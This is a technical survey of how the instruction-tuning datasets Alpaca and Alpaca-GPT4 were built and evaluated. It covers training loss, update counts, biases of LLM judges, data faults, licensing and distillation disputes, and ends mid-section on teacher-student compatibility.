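# Alpaca-GPT4, LIMA, AlpaGasus and No Robots: how instruction-tuning datasets are built and what that does to the fine-tuned model

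## How instruction tuning works and how its results are measured

An instruction-tuning dataset is a collection of requests, each paired with a good answer. Developers use these datasets to turn a language model that only continues text into an assistant that does what a user asks. Five open datasets from 2023 (Alpaca, Alpaca-GPT4, LIMA, AlpaGasus and No Robots) became standard in research on how many and what kind of examples this takes. They range from 1,000 to 52,000 examples, and some researchers reported that the smaller ones produced better assistants. To judge that claim, readers need to know what the training does to a model and how researchers score the result.

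### From base model to assistant

A base model is a language model that has only been pretrained, which means it has been trained on a huge amount of raw text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Given the start of a document, it produces a plausible continuation, but a plausible continuation of a request is often not an answer.

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* compares how two models responded to a prompt asking them to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 base model, produced more requests of the same sort, such as explaining gravity or the big bang to a six-year-old. This was a reasonable prediction of what would come next, because the prompt could easily come from a list of exercises. InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained further, partly on answers that people wrote, began telling the story of the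 moon landing.

Base models can also fail to stop. In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked ten AI agents to turn one base model, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, into an assistant. Assistants end an answer with a special token. NVIDIA's pretraining had never trained that token, so the base model kept generating text, and each agent had to teach its model to stop.

Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), is further training of a base model on examples. An example consists of an instruction, sometimes an extra input, and a response. Stanford CRFM's *Alpaca* (2023) was a version of Meta's LLaMA 7B model after training on 52,000 of them. Levanter's *Fine Tuning*, a guide to a software library for training models, shows one from the Alpaca data:

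| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Instruction | Classify the following statement as true or false. |
| Input | The Supreme Court is the highest court in the US. |
| Response | True |

About 40% of Alpaca's examples have an input in addition to the instruction, according to the dataset's description on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and data. Before training, a script puts the fields into a fixed template that opens by announcing an instruction. The model then receives one continuous text, as it did in pretraining.

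### The training loss

The training program goes through the response one token at a time. At each step it takes the probability that the model gave to the token that really comes next, and it adds up the negative logarithms:

loss = − Σⱼ log p(rⱼ | instruction, r₁, …, rⱼ₋₁)

Here rⱼ is the j-th token of the response, and "instruction" includes the input if there is one. A token the model gave a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, while one it gave 0.01 adds about 4.6. The program then shifts the model's parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the total loss. The loss doesn't depend on whether the response is true, so the model is trained to reproduce wrong answers in the dataset in the same way as right ones.

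*On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues, 2025) defines the conventional loss as this sum over the whole dataset, divided by the total number of response tokens. Under this definition, a 500-token response counts ten times as much as a 50-token one.

The instruction's tokens appear in the condition, to the right of the bar, but they usually add no terms of their own to the sum. Practitioners call this masking the prompt. The usual reason, given in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), is that the model should learn to write the assistant's part, and that a loss on the user's question wastes training signal and can lead the model to memorise prompts. Alpaca's developers masked the prompt, according to *Jais and Jais-chat* (2023), the report on an Arabic-centred model whose developers did the same.

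Masking may not be the best choice. Huerta-Enochian and Ko (2024), in *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, found that when responses are short, giving prompt tokens a small weight (0.01 to 0.5, compared with 1 for response tokens) improves results on multiple-choice and short-answer tests. Chatterjee and colleagues trained 525 models with different weights on prompt and response. The conventional setting did not have the best average score in any of their 15 pairings of model and dataset, and the best setting beat it by 6.55% on average. That figure probably overstates the advantage of other settings, because it compares the best of 35 settings, picked after the scores were known, with one chosen beforehand.

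### Epochs, batches and updates

The program works through the data in batches and changes the model once per batch. Each change is an update. The batch size is the number of examples in a batch, the learning rate sets how big a step each update takes, and an epoch is one full pass through the dataset. So

updates = examples × epochs / batch size

Chatterjee and colleagues trained on LIMA's 1,000 examples for five epochs and on a cleaned copy of Alpaca's 52,000 for two, both in batches of 64. This gave about 78 updates on LIMA and 1,625 on Alpaca. Comparisons between small and large datasets therefore often involve training runs of different lengths as well.

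Even with the number of examples fixed, practice varies a lot. Moon, Seo and Lim (2025), in *Call for Rigor in Reporting Quality of Instruction Tuning Data*, collected the settings of studies that had all trained the same base model, Llama-2-7B, on 1,000 examples. Some of those settings, with the updates that follow from the formula:

| Epochs | Batch size | Learning rate | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
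| 3 | 128 | 0.00002 | 23 |
| 3 | 32 | 0.00005 | 94 |
| 15 | 128 | 0.00001 | 117 |
| 15, with early stopping (LIMA's own) | 64 | 0.00001 | at most 234 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.00001 | 375 |

The longest run has sixteen times as many updates as the shortest. Moon and colleagues showed that training choices like this can alone change which of two datasets ranks higher.

### Quantity, quality and diversity

A dataset's builder can vary the number of examples, the quality of the responses, and the diversity of the prompts, which is how many different kinds of request they cover. Diversity is harder to measure than quantity, but 1,000 requests for poems are less diverse than 1,000 requests spread over poems, recipes, code and tax questions.

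Response quality means roughly how correct, relevant and well written the responses are, but there is no agreed way to measure it, so every study uses some proxy. LIMA relied on manual judgment and on votes in web forums. AlpaGasus used a grader, a language model that scores each example, and dropped the examples with low scores. *Long Is More for Alignment* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) selected the longest responses. Moon and colleagues describe another practice, calling data good if it produces a good model. Producing a good model is a sensible goal for a dataset, but defining quality this way makes "the model did well because the data was of high quality" true by definition.

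These properties also change together. Removing low-scoring examples shrinks the dataset and can remove whole kinds of request along with the bad responses. To find out whether the grader's scores helped, researchers need a random baseline, a subset of the same size drawn at random from the same pool.

### Two ways to score a model

In a preference test, two models answer the same request and their answers are compared to see which is better. A model's win rate is the share of requests on which its answer is preferred. People can pick the better answer, as on Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors question two anonymous models side by side and vote. Human votes are slow and expensive to collect, so most dataset studies use a judge, another language model instructed to compare or score the answers.

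Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, introduced MT-Bench, one of the standard judged tests. It has 80 questions in eight categories such as writing, mathematics and coding, each with a follow-up. One asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii and then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. In the common form of the test, GPT-4 marks each of the 160 answers from 1 to 10, and the tested model's score is the average.

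AlpacaEval has 805 instructions and no follow-ups. According to *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024), a judge compares the model's answer with a fixed baseline model's, and the score is the win rate, so the baseline itself would get 50%. The first version used text-davinci-003, a 2022 OpenAI model, as its baseline. The second uses the much stronger GPT-4 Turbo, against which Alpaca 7B wins 2.6% of the time. Win rates from the two versions are not comparable.

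Benchmarks with fixed answers need no judge. MMLU, the most common in this literature, has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, from the humanities to the sciences, and a program checks the model's choices against the answer key. In IFEval, a program checks whether the model followed its instructions. By late 2026 researchers had moved to harder tests. Huang and colleagues used MMLU-Pro, GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and competition mathematics, along with WildBench and Arena-Hard in place of the older MT-Bench and AlpacaEval.

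### What judges get wrong

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found evidence for using language models as judges. GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of MT-Bench comparisons, excluding ties, while two experts agreed with each other on 81%. With ties included, the figures fell to 66% and 63%. But a judge that agrees with people most of the time can still be consistently biased in the cases where it disagrees.

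One such bias comes from the order of the answers. When Zheng and colleagues showed judges two similar answers in both orders, GPT-4 kept its verdict 65% of the time and Claude-v1 only 24%. The usual remedy is to ask twice, with the answers swapped, and count a win only if the same answer wins both times.

Evidence of order bias in newer judges is mixed. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested five of them and found an order bias of at most 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1, which he called negligible. But the test used pairs of identical answers, for which a tie is the obvious verdict, and the judges of 2023 also passed it. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025), in *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, had GPT-4o choose between different answers to AlpacaEval's instructions, and swapping the order of the answers changed its choice in 58.3% of cases. A judge that guessed without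 favoring either position would change its choice at most half the time, so indecision alone cannot explain this rate.

Length matters more for instruction tuning, because datasets differ so much in how long their responses are. Dubois and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo either to be concise or to give as much detail as possible, and its AlpacaEval win rate against its own standard answers went from 22.9% to 64.3%. Their correction fits a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

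p(judge prefers the model) = logistic(model term + length term + instruction term)

Setting the length term to zero then estimates the win rate the model would have had if its answers were as long as the baseline's. After the correction, the same two prompts gave 41.9% and 51.6%. The correction also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking of models from 0.94 to 0.98. The correlation was lower for 23 mostly newer models, for which Liu and colleagues got about 0.75 with the correction and 0.76 without.

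Judge models now differ on length. Soumik compared answers with padded versions nearly three times as long. Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly preferred the padded versions (+0.44 and +0.40), GPT-4o showed almost no preference, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the short ones. Formatting had a larger effect. Four of the five judges strongly favoured text with headings and bullet points over plain prose with the same content. On a sample of 30 pairs, they chose the formatted text 73% to 97% of the time, while two human readers chose it 57% of the time. Human voters also favoured longer answers, which won 72% of the decisive votes in Huang and colleagues' blind comparisons. Some of that preference is surely legitimate, since a longer answer may be more complete.

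An experiment in *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) shows most clearly how much style can outweigh content. The researchers took one model's answers to the Arena-Hard questions and made them worse in different ways. Changing an important fact in every answer lowered the judged score by 13%, while compressing the answers lowered it by 63% and making them sarcastic lowered it by 96%.

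Judges may also favour their own answers and those of related models. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 25% higher, but considered their data too limited to establish whether the models favoured themselves. In Liu and colleagues' comparison of 23 models, GPT-4o as judge ranked an earlier version of itself first, while human votes placed it third. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) also notes a "preference leakage" toward particular model families. This matters for instruction tuning because many datasets take their responses from a teacher model. If GPT-4 is both teacher and judge, it may reward the fine-tuned model for copying its style. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends using a different judge.

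### Why the two kinds of test can disagree

Zheng and colleagues scored several versions of LLaMA on both MMLU and MT-Bench. One was Vicuna, which is LLaMA fine-tuned on conversations that ChatGPT users had shared.

| Model | Tokens of instruction tuning | MMLU | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | none | 35.2 | 2.74 |
| LLaMA-13B | none | 47.0 | 2.61 |
| Alpaca-7B | 4.4 million | 40.1 | 4.54 |
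| Vicuna-7B, selected data | 4.8 million | 37.3 | 5.95 |
| Vicuna-7B, all data | 370 million | 47.1 | 6.00 |

The base model LLaMA-13B scores about as high as the fully trained Vicuna-7B on MMLU, which tests knowledge, but less than half as high on MT-Bench. The two Vicuna rows bear on the dispute about small datasets. Training on about 3,000 selected conversations was enough to bring the MT-Bench score to nearly 6. Training on about 77 times as much data added almost nothing to that score, but it added ten points on MMLU. The small set would therefore seem sufficient to someone who looked only at MT-Bench.

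Some disagreements between measures have a more trivial cause, the format of the answers. GPQA Diamond requires a last line in a set form, and one model in Huang and colleagues' study left it out of 1,504 of its 1,584 answers. It scored 2.3%, where random guessing would give 25%. Another model, which had learned to reason at great length, had the best score of the ten on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, but came eighth in the human ratings because its reasoning often used up the space for an answer, so people saw a short or cut-off response.

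Benchmark scores and human ratings sometimes agree. *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) reports high correlations between human evaluations and many fixed-answer benchmarks, including parts of MMLU. Huang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.73 between overall benchmark progress and human ratings, but 0.10 for AIME alone. Agreement is most likely when the models differ in size and pretraining, because a more capable model tends to do better on both measures. Studies of instruction-tuning data usually hold the base model fixed and change only the examples, which removes much of the reason for the two scores to move together.

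## Alpaca: 52,000 examples generated by text-davinci-003

Alpaca is the oldest of the five datasets and the source for two of the others, Alpaca-GPT4 and AlpaGasus. A group at Stanford University released it in March 2023. A language model wrote almost all of it using Self-Instruct, a method another research group had published three months earlier.

### Self-Instruct

In 2022, developers who wanted instruction data could pay people to write it or reuse collections of academic language-processing tasks. In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) argued that human-written data is expensive and mostly covers familiar kinds of task, so they had GPT-3 write the data and then trained GPT-3 on it.

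GPT-3 was a base model, so the researchers couldn't rely on it to follow a request for new tasks and instead gave it an unfinished document to continue. They and their labmates wrote 175 seed tasks, each an instruction with one worked example. A script then drew eight instructions from the pool, usually six from the seeds and two that GPT-3 had written in earlier rounds, and numbered them under the line "Come up with a series of tasks". The prompt ended with "Task 9:", and GPT-3 continued the list.

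GPT-3 then wrote a response to each new instruction, along with an input if the task needed one. For most tasks it wrote the input first, but this worked badly for classification. When the task was to detect grammatical errors, for instance, GPT-3 usually wrote grammatically correct sentences, so most of the answers would have been the same. The researchers therefore had GPT-3 identify the classification tasks and, for those, list the possible labels before writing an input to fit each one.

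Filters then removed near-duplicates. A new instruction entered the pool only if its similarity to every instruction already there was below 0.7. The similarity measure was ROUGE-L, which in its usual form is

similarity = 2L / (m + n)

Here m and n are the lengths of the two texts in words, and L is the length of the longest sequence of words that appears in both, with gaps allowed. "Write a poem about the sea" and "Write a short poem about the sea" score 12/13, or 0.92, so the second would be rejected. "Compose some verses on the ocean" scores only 0.17 against the first and would be accepted, although it asks for the same thing. The filter guarantees varied wording, which is not quite the same as prompt diversity. Other rules dropped instructions that mentioned images or graphs, and responses that just repeated the input.

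The process yielded 52,445 instructions with 82,439 input-response pairs and cost about $600. One of the researchers checked a random sample of 200 examples. In that sample, 92% of the instructions described a valid task, but only 58% of the responses were correct and acceptable, and 54% of the examples were sound in every part.

GPT-3 learned to follow instructions from this data even though almost half the examples had some fault. Training raised its ROUGE-L score against the reference answers (on a scale of 0 to 100) from 6.8 to 39.9 on 119 language-processing tasks. An early InstructGPT model trained with human-written answers, text-davinci-001, scored 40.8.

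Wang and colleagues also varied the quantity and quality of the data. Human ratings improved as the number of generated instructions grew, but almost levelled off after 16,000. When text-davinci-003 rewrote the responses to all the instructions, the model trained on them did 10% better.

### What the Stanford team changed

The Alpaca team went further in that direction and had text-davinci-003 write the instructions as well as the responses. The team also simplified the procedure, as Stanford's notes on the code explain:

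| | Self-Instruct | Alpaca |
|---|---|---|
| Model that wrote the data | GPT-3 (davinci), a base model | text-davinci-003, already instruction-tuned |
| New instructions per request | at most 7 | 20 |
| Separate procedure for classification | yes | no |
| Input-response pairs per instruction | one or more | one |
| Cost of generating the data | about $600 | under $500 |

The most important change was the switch to text-davinci-003, which could follow instructions, so the team could list its requirements in the prompt. The switch also meant that Alpaca trained a small model to imitate a stronger model, which researchers call distillation, whereas Self-Instruct had trained a model on its own output.

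Asking for 20 instructions at once accounted for most of the savings, and the data cost about one cent per example. The team reported that its instructions were much more diverse than Self-Instruct's, but based this on a preliminary look at the main verbs and objects.

The team then trained LLaMA 7B on the data for three epochs in batches of 128, or about 1,220 updates. According to Stanford CRFM, this took three hours on eight Nvidia A100 GPUs and cost under $100. The project therefore cost less than $600 in total, not counting the far larger sums Meta and OpenAI had spent on the two models it depended on.

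### The first evaluation

In the one formal test in Stanford CRFM's announcement, the five student authors compared answers from Alpaca and text-davinci-003 without knowing which model had written which. The instructions came from the Self-Instruct test set, which covers everyday uses such as email, social media and productivity tools. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 won 89. The team was "quite surprised" that such a small model had done so well.

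This is weak evidence that the two models were equally good. With 179 decided comparisons, the 95% confidence interval for Alpaca's win rate is about 43% to 58%. The raters had built one of the models, and they tested only single requests, with no follow-up questions.

The test set also suited Alpaca because it came from Wang and colleagues, the Self-Instruct team that had written the seed tasks. They matched each seed instruction with the most similar one in the test set and found an average ROUGE-L similarity of 0.34, compared with 0.21 when they did the same with the 119 academic tasks. Because Alpaca had learned to imitate text-davinci-003, the two models' answers probably looked alike, so a rater who didn't check the facts would have had little reason to prefer either.

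Alpaca seemed weaker on facts. Stanford CRFM noted that it often hallucinated (stated false things as fact), even compared with text-davinci-003. In one published example, Alpaca said the capital of Tanzania was Dar es Salaam, but it has been Dodoma since 1974. Errors like this may come from LLaMA's pretraining rather than from the dataset.

### Faults in the data

The most detailed inspection of the data came from Huawei, in *CoachLM* (Liu, Tao and colleagues, 2023). Seventeen language experts reviewed a random sample of 6,000 examples and first set aside 1,088 as unsuitable for revision. Many of these were impossible to carry out. One instruction requests a creative title for an article, but the input is just "[Link to an article]". Another requests a list of the products in a photo, and the input is "(photo of a grocery store)". text-davinci-003 had no articles or photos to attach when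 it generated these tasks, so it wrote placeholders. Based on the paper's percentages, about 450 examples had an invalid input like the missing article and about 70 depended on images, audio or video, which is almost 9% of the sample in total.

Such examples may harm the model as well as waste training. If the response is a made-up title, the model learns to answer as though it had read an article that it was never given. Liu and colleagues suspected that infeasible instructions make hallucination worse for a similar reason, but did not test this separately.

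The experts found faults in 46.8% of the roughly 4,900 examples that remained, but their standard was very high. They had to revise each example until it scored at least 95 out of 100, and the top points went to rich detail and a warm tone. In 43.7% of the revised responses, the main change was to add explanation, background or further points of view, and in another 23.3% it was to layout or tone. Only 6.7% mainly needed corrections of fact, calculation or common sense, which comes to about 3% of the examples reviewed. The share of wrong answers could be higher, because another 24.5% of the revised responses were rewritten for fluency, relevance or logic, and some of those were surely wrong too.

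The experts mostly objected that the responses were too thin. Alpaca's responses average 43.9 words, more than twice Self-Instruct's 18.9 but still short for an assistant. A typical example, from a copy of the data on Hugging Face, has nothing wrong with it but gives little detail. The response to a request for three tips for staying healthy recommends a balanced diet, regular exercise and enough sleep, in three sentences totaling 32 words.

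Stanford CRFM observed that Alpaca's answers were typically shorter than ChatGPT's and attributed this to the short outputs of text-davinci-003. Because GPT-4 and many other judges favour longer answers, Alpaca was at a disadvantage in later preference tests even when its answers were correct.

### AlpacaDataCleaned

Volunteers began to repair the data within about a week. Gene Ruebsamen, a machine-learning engineer, opened the repository AlpacaDataCleaned on 21 March 2023. Ecosyste.ms' *awesome-llama* lists 11 contributors and 175 sets of changes, about two thirds of them Ruebsamen's. According to SourcePulse's *AlpacaDataCleaned*, the problems they addressed included hallucinations, wrong answers, empty outputs and separate instructions that had run together. The cleaned set became a standard resource. PyTorch's *alpaca_cleaned_dataset* documents a built-in function for loading it in torchtune,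 a PyTorch library for fine-tuning.

On 8 April 2023, the Cleaned Alpaca project replaced about 50,000 uncurated entries with data from Alpaca-GPT4, in which GPT-4 answers the same instructions. The date and number come from English library's *Cleaned Alpaca Dataset*, a repost of the project's description. "Cleaned Alpaca" can therefore mean either text-davinci-003's data with some repairs or a dataset written mostly by GPT-4, so studies that use the name aren't necessarily comparable.

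Liu and colleagues measured what cleaning did to the fine-tuned model. They describe the cleaned data as a subset of Alpaca's examples corrected with regular expressions (search patterns for text), which suggests the version from before the GPT-4 answers. They compared models based on LLaMA 7B on four sets of prompts, whose names end in the number of prompts. The judge was PandaLM, a small model built for comparing answers, and the opponent was a fixed set of reference answers. These are the win rates, with a tie counted as half a win:

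| Training data | CoachLM150 | PandaLM170 | Vicuna80 | Self-Instruct252 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Alpaca | 48.0% | 62.6% | 38.8% | 53.8% |
| AlpacaDataCleaned | 46.7% | 62.9% | 41.9% | 52.8% |
| Alpaca with 2,301 examples revised by experts | 52.0% | 65.3% | 42.5% | 55.0% |
| Alpaca revised throughout by CoachLM | 67.7% | 83.5% | 46.9% | 76.0% |

Cleaning had no consistent effect. The model trained on the cleaned data did slightly better on two sets of prompts and slightly worse on the other two. Its largest lead, 3.1 points on Vicuna80, amounts to two or three answers. The experts revised only about 4% of the dataset, and scores rose by one to four points on all four sets, but chance could also produce gains that small on so few prompts.

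The last row shows a much larger gain, between 8 and 22 points. It comes from CoachLM, a language model that Liu and colleagues trained on the experts' revisions and then used to revise nearly the whole dataset. CoachLM also lengthened the average response from 44 words to 143, so the judge may have been rewarding length. Human reviewers preferred the resulting model as well, by 64.3 points to 58.6 on a scale of 100. Fuller answers made a clear difference in these tests, but removing obvious errors did not. The errors could still matter, because PandaLM compares whole answers and a test of factual accuracy might have given a different result.

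Both projects kept the full range of instructions and tried to improve the examples. AlpaGasus instead discarded more than 80% of the examples.

### The licence and OpenAI's terms

Stanford CRFM prohibited commercial use of Alpaca because Meta had licensed LLaMA for non-commercial use only, OpenAI's terms of use prohibited developing models that compete with OpenAI, and the team had not built adequate safety measures. A developer could avoid LLaMA's licence by training a different base model on the same data, but OpenAI's terms concern the data itself, because text-davinci-003 generated the responses.

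The dataset has a CC BY-NC 4.0 licence, which lets people copy and adapt it for non-commercial purposes. Stanford later added to its notes that people should use models trained on the dataset only for research. The team published Alpaca's parameters only as differences from LLaMA's, so users needed Meta's model to reconstruct Alpaca. The AlpacaDataCleaned repository has an Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use, but its volunteers could not lift restrictions on material from Stanford and OpenAI.

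OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), in force since 1 January, still forbid individual users to "use Output to develop models that compete with OpenAI", even though users own their output. The agreement binds the user who generated the text, but it is much less clear how far it binds somebody else who later downloads that text as part of a dataset.

Business customers and developers who use the API have a separate contract with OpenAI, and its May 2025 version makes two exceptions to the ban. Customers may use output to train models that mainly classify or organise data, provided they don't distribute or sell those models, and they may use it to fine-tune OpenAI's own models through its services. A publicly released assistant like Alpaca fits neither exception, but the contract does not define "compete", so whether the ban covers a non-commercial research model is open to argument. *Regulatory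 gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compares how the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI affect academic research, and finds substantial variation.

The larger change since 2023 is in the scale of the practice and how companies and governments respond to it. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of breaking the company's terms by collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is about 300 times the number of examples in Alpaca. Anthropic described distillation itself as a legitimate method that AI companies routinely apply to their own models.

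In a joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns in September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) named six companies and presented the companies' violations of terms of use as part of a threat to American technological leadership. OpenAI and Anthropic have since made it harder to collect their models' outputs, and many Chinese developers are turning to Google's Gemini models instead, according to The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down*.

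## Alpaca-GPT4: the same instructions answered by a stronger model

In April 2023, a few weeks after Alpaca's release, Peng, Li and colleagues at Microsoft Research ran something close to a controlled experiment on it. In *Instruction Tuning with GPT-4*, they kept Alpaca's 52,000 instructions and had GPT-4 write new responses. They then trained the same base model, LLaMA 7B, on Alpaca's training schedule, so any difference between the two assistants should come from the responses.

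### How GPT-4 wrote the responses

A script put each instruction into Alpaca's template, which has separate versions for tasks with and without an input, then sent the text to GPT-4 and stored one answer. The temperature was 1.0 and no tokens were excluded, so GPT-4 drew each token at random according to its own probabilities, and a second run would have produced a different dataset. The script capped answers at 512 tokens, or very roughly 380 words.

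The procedure did nothing about bad instructions. The request for a title for a missing article, for example, went to GPT-4 as it stood.

GPT-4 answered one request at a time, with up to 512 tokens for each answer, while text-davinci-003 had written Alpaca's tasks and answers twenty at a time. Some of the difference between the two sets of responses may therefore come from how they were generated rather than from the models.

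The most obvious difference is length. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (Wang, Ivison and colleagues, 2023), a comparison of twelve instruction datasets, reports that GPT-4's responses are on average about two and a half times as long as the original Alpaca responses. Peng and colleagues extracted the main verb and its object from each response, such as "approve" and "budget", and found that the most frequent pairs differed between the two sets.

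*Instruction Tuning with GPT-4* also reports that Alpaca's outputs had a longer tail, meaning more unusual cases, and suggests this was probably because similar instructions had been filtered out of Alpaca. That can't be the reason, because GPT-4 answered the same filtered instructions. If the tail refers to output length, the 512-token cap is a more likely cause.

### The companion data

Peng and colleagues released three more datasets. The first is a Chinese version, for which ChatGPT translated the instructions and GPT-4 answered them in Chinese. The second contains GPT-4's answers to the 68,000 tasks in the core of Unnatural Instructions, another machine-written dataset. The third contains GPT-4's ratings, on a scale of 1 to 10, of responses from itself, GPT-3.5 and OPT-IML (an instruction-tuned model from Meta).

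The ratings served to train a reward model, a model that takes a request and a response and returns a number for how good the response is. It had 1.3 billion parameters. Each time GPT-4 had rated one response above another, training lowered

loss = − log σ(r(x, y_high) − r(x, y_low))

where x is the request, r is the reward model's score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss is small when the reward model gives the response GPT-4 preferred a much higher score. Peng and colleagues then had their assistant write five answers to each test question and ranked them with the reward model. GPT-4, acting as judge, agreed with the order. That is some evidence that the reward model had learned GPT-4's preferences, but it doesn't show whether people share them.

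All the data is for research and non-commercial use only, according to the project page of *Instruction Tuning with GPT-4*.

### Better than Alpaca, but not close to GPT-4

Crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk compared the model trained on GPT-4's responses with Alpaca on the 252 instructions of the Self-Instruct test set. On helpfulness, the new model got 54.12% of the votes and Alpaca got 19.74%, which is a 73% win rate excluding ties. On honesty and harmlessness, most votes were ties, and Alpaca was slightly ahead among the rest. These two results don't mean much, because few of these everyday requests invite a harmful answer and, as in Alpaca's first evaluation, the raters may not have checked facts.

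The same workers rated the new model about level with GPT-4 on all three criteria, and Peng and colleagues concluded that training on GPT-4's data can give performance "very comparable" to the original. Their second test contradicts this conclusion. GPT-4 scored pairs of answers to 80 questions from 1 to 10, and the new 7B model beat a 13B version of Alpaca but still scored below large commercial chatbots such as GPT-4. Part of that gap could be due to GPT-4 preferring its own answers.

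It can't explain the results of tests with fixed answers. Wang, Ivison and colleagues trained LLaMA 13B, a base model almost twice as large, on both datasets:

| Test | LLaMA 13B, untuned | Alpaca | Alpaca-GPT4 | GPT-4 itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 42.3 | 45.0 | 46.9 | 82.4 |
| GSM (school mathematics) | 14.5 | 9.5 | 16.5 | 92.5 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 39.3 | 36.6 | 38.8 | 88.0 |
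| Codex-Eval (coding) | 28.6 | 29.9 | 36.6 | 94.1 |
| TyDiQA (questions in 11 languages) | 43.2 | 31.1 | 23.5 | 70.8 |
| AlpacaEval, win rate against text-davinci-003 | – | 21.9 | 63.1 | 93.5 |

The model trained on GPT-4's responses solved 16.5% of the mathematics problems, compared with 92.5% for GPT-4. The crowd workers evidently compared how the answers read, and a small model learns a teacher model's style more easily than its knowledge.

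The table also shows that GPT-4's responses were better training data than text-davinci-003's. Training on them gave higher scores on every test except TyDiQA. The lead was 2 to 7 points on the tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, and 41 points on AlpacaEval. The study used the first version of AlpacaEval, which does not correct for length. Across the study's 13B models, the win rate correlated at 0.96 with the average number of different tokens in a model's answers, so longer and more varied text may account for much of the 41-point lead.

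Longer answers can also lower a model's score. Peng and colleagues compared answers with reference answers from Unnatural Instructions using ROUGE-L, the measure of shared word sequences that Self-Instruct used to remove near-duplicates. Alpaca had the highest average, ahead of both the new model and GPT-4. Peng and colleagues explain that GPT-4 and the new model often include the right short answer but add words around it. If the reference answer is "Paris", for example, the answer "Paris" scores 1, but "The capital of France is Paris" scores 2 × 1 / (1 + 6), or 0.29. The order reversed for longer reference answers. The fall on TyDiQA may have a similar cause, since its score also depends on word overlap. However, Wang, Ivison and colleagues suspect that the models lost some of their ability in other languages during training on mostly English data.

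### The comparison on a newer base model

Xie, Syu and Lee (2024), in *Non-instructional Fine-tuning*, repeated the comparison on Mistral-7B, a stronger base model than LLaMA. Mistral-7B scored 3.73 on MT-Bench before fine-tuning, 5.67 after fine-tuning on Alpaca and 6.56 after fine-tuning on Alpaca-GPT4. The advantage of GPT-4's responses therefore isn't limited to LLaMA, although GPT-4 again judged the models' answers.

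Two sets of only 10,000 examples gave slightly higher scores, 6.75 and 6.87, though neither contained any instructions. To build them, Xie and colleagues cut web articles off at a random point and had a model write the rest, GPT-4 Turbo for one set and Claude 3 Haiku for the other. Mistral-7B scored only 3.57 when trained on 80,000 original articles, so the higher scores came from the model-written text.

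Haiku was the smallest of three Claude 3 models that Xie and colleagues tried as teachers, and for Mistral-7B it was the best:

| Base model | Haiku (smallest) | Sonnet | Opus (largest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 6.87 | 6.45 | 6.63 |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.51 | 6.16 | 5.56 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.38 | 7.50 | 7.65 |

Only the 70B model did best with the largest teacher. The differences are small for a test of 80 questions, but larger studies have found the same kind of reversal.

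### When a stronger teacher gives worse data

Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning*, ran the Alpaca-GPT4 experiment on a much larger scale. They had 19 open models each answer the same 100,000 instructions, then trained five small base models (1.5 to 4 billion parameters) on each set of responses. They scored each trained model by averaging its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 and its win rate on Arena-Hard.

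Larger teachers often did worse than smaller ones from the same family. Gemma 2 9B was a better teacher than Gemma 2 27B for almost all the base models, and Llama 3.1 70B was better than Llama 3.1 405B. Xu and colleagues call this the Larger Models' Paradox. But Qwen2.5 72B, the largest of its family, was one of the two best teachers overall.

In a separate test with a 4B base model and another 100,000 instructions, some of them from Alpaca-GPT4, they added GPT-4 as a teacher. It came last:

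| Teacher | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 19.2% | 13.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 13.9% | 12.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 13.5% | 10.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 9.5% | 8.3% |
| GPT-4 | 6.6% | 4.8% |

Xu and colleagues suspected that the judges, which were GPT models, had scored GPT-4 lower because its responses were shorter. But GPT-4 was also last after the length correction, so length probably isn't the whole explanation. Formatting might also play a part, since judges tend to give higher scores to responses with headings and bullet points. So might age, since GPT-4 dates from March 2023 and the other teachers came out more than a year later. GPT-4's responses were the best available when Peng and colleagues built their dataset, but by late 2024 a free 9B model was the better choice, at least by these tests.

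For the reversals within families, Xu and colleagues blame poor compatibility between teacher and student (the model in training). They compare it to giving a college textbook to a primary school pupil. To predict which teacher will work best without training on every dataset, they proposed a compatibility-adjusted reward:

CAR = r / (1 + β · L)

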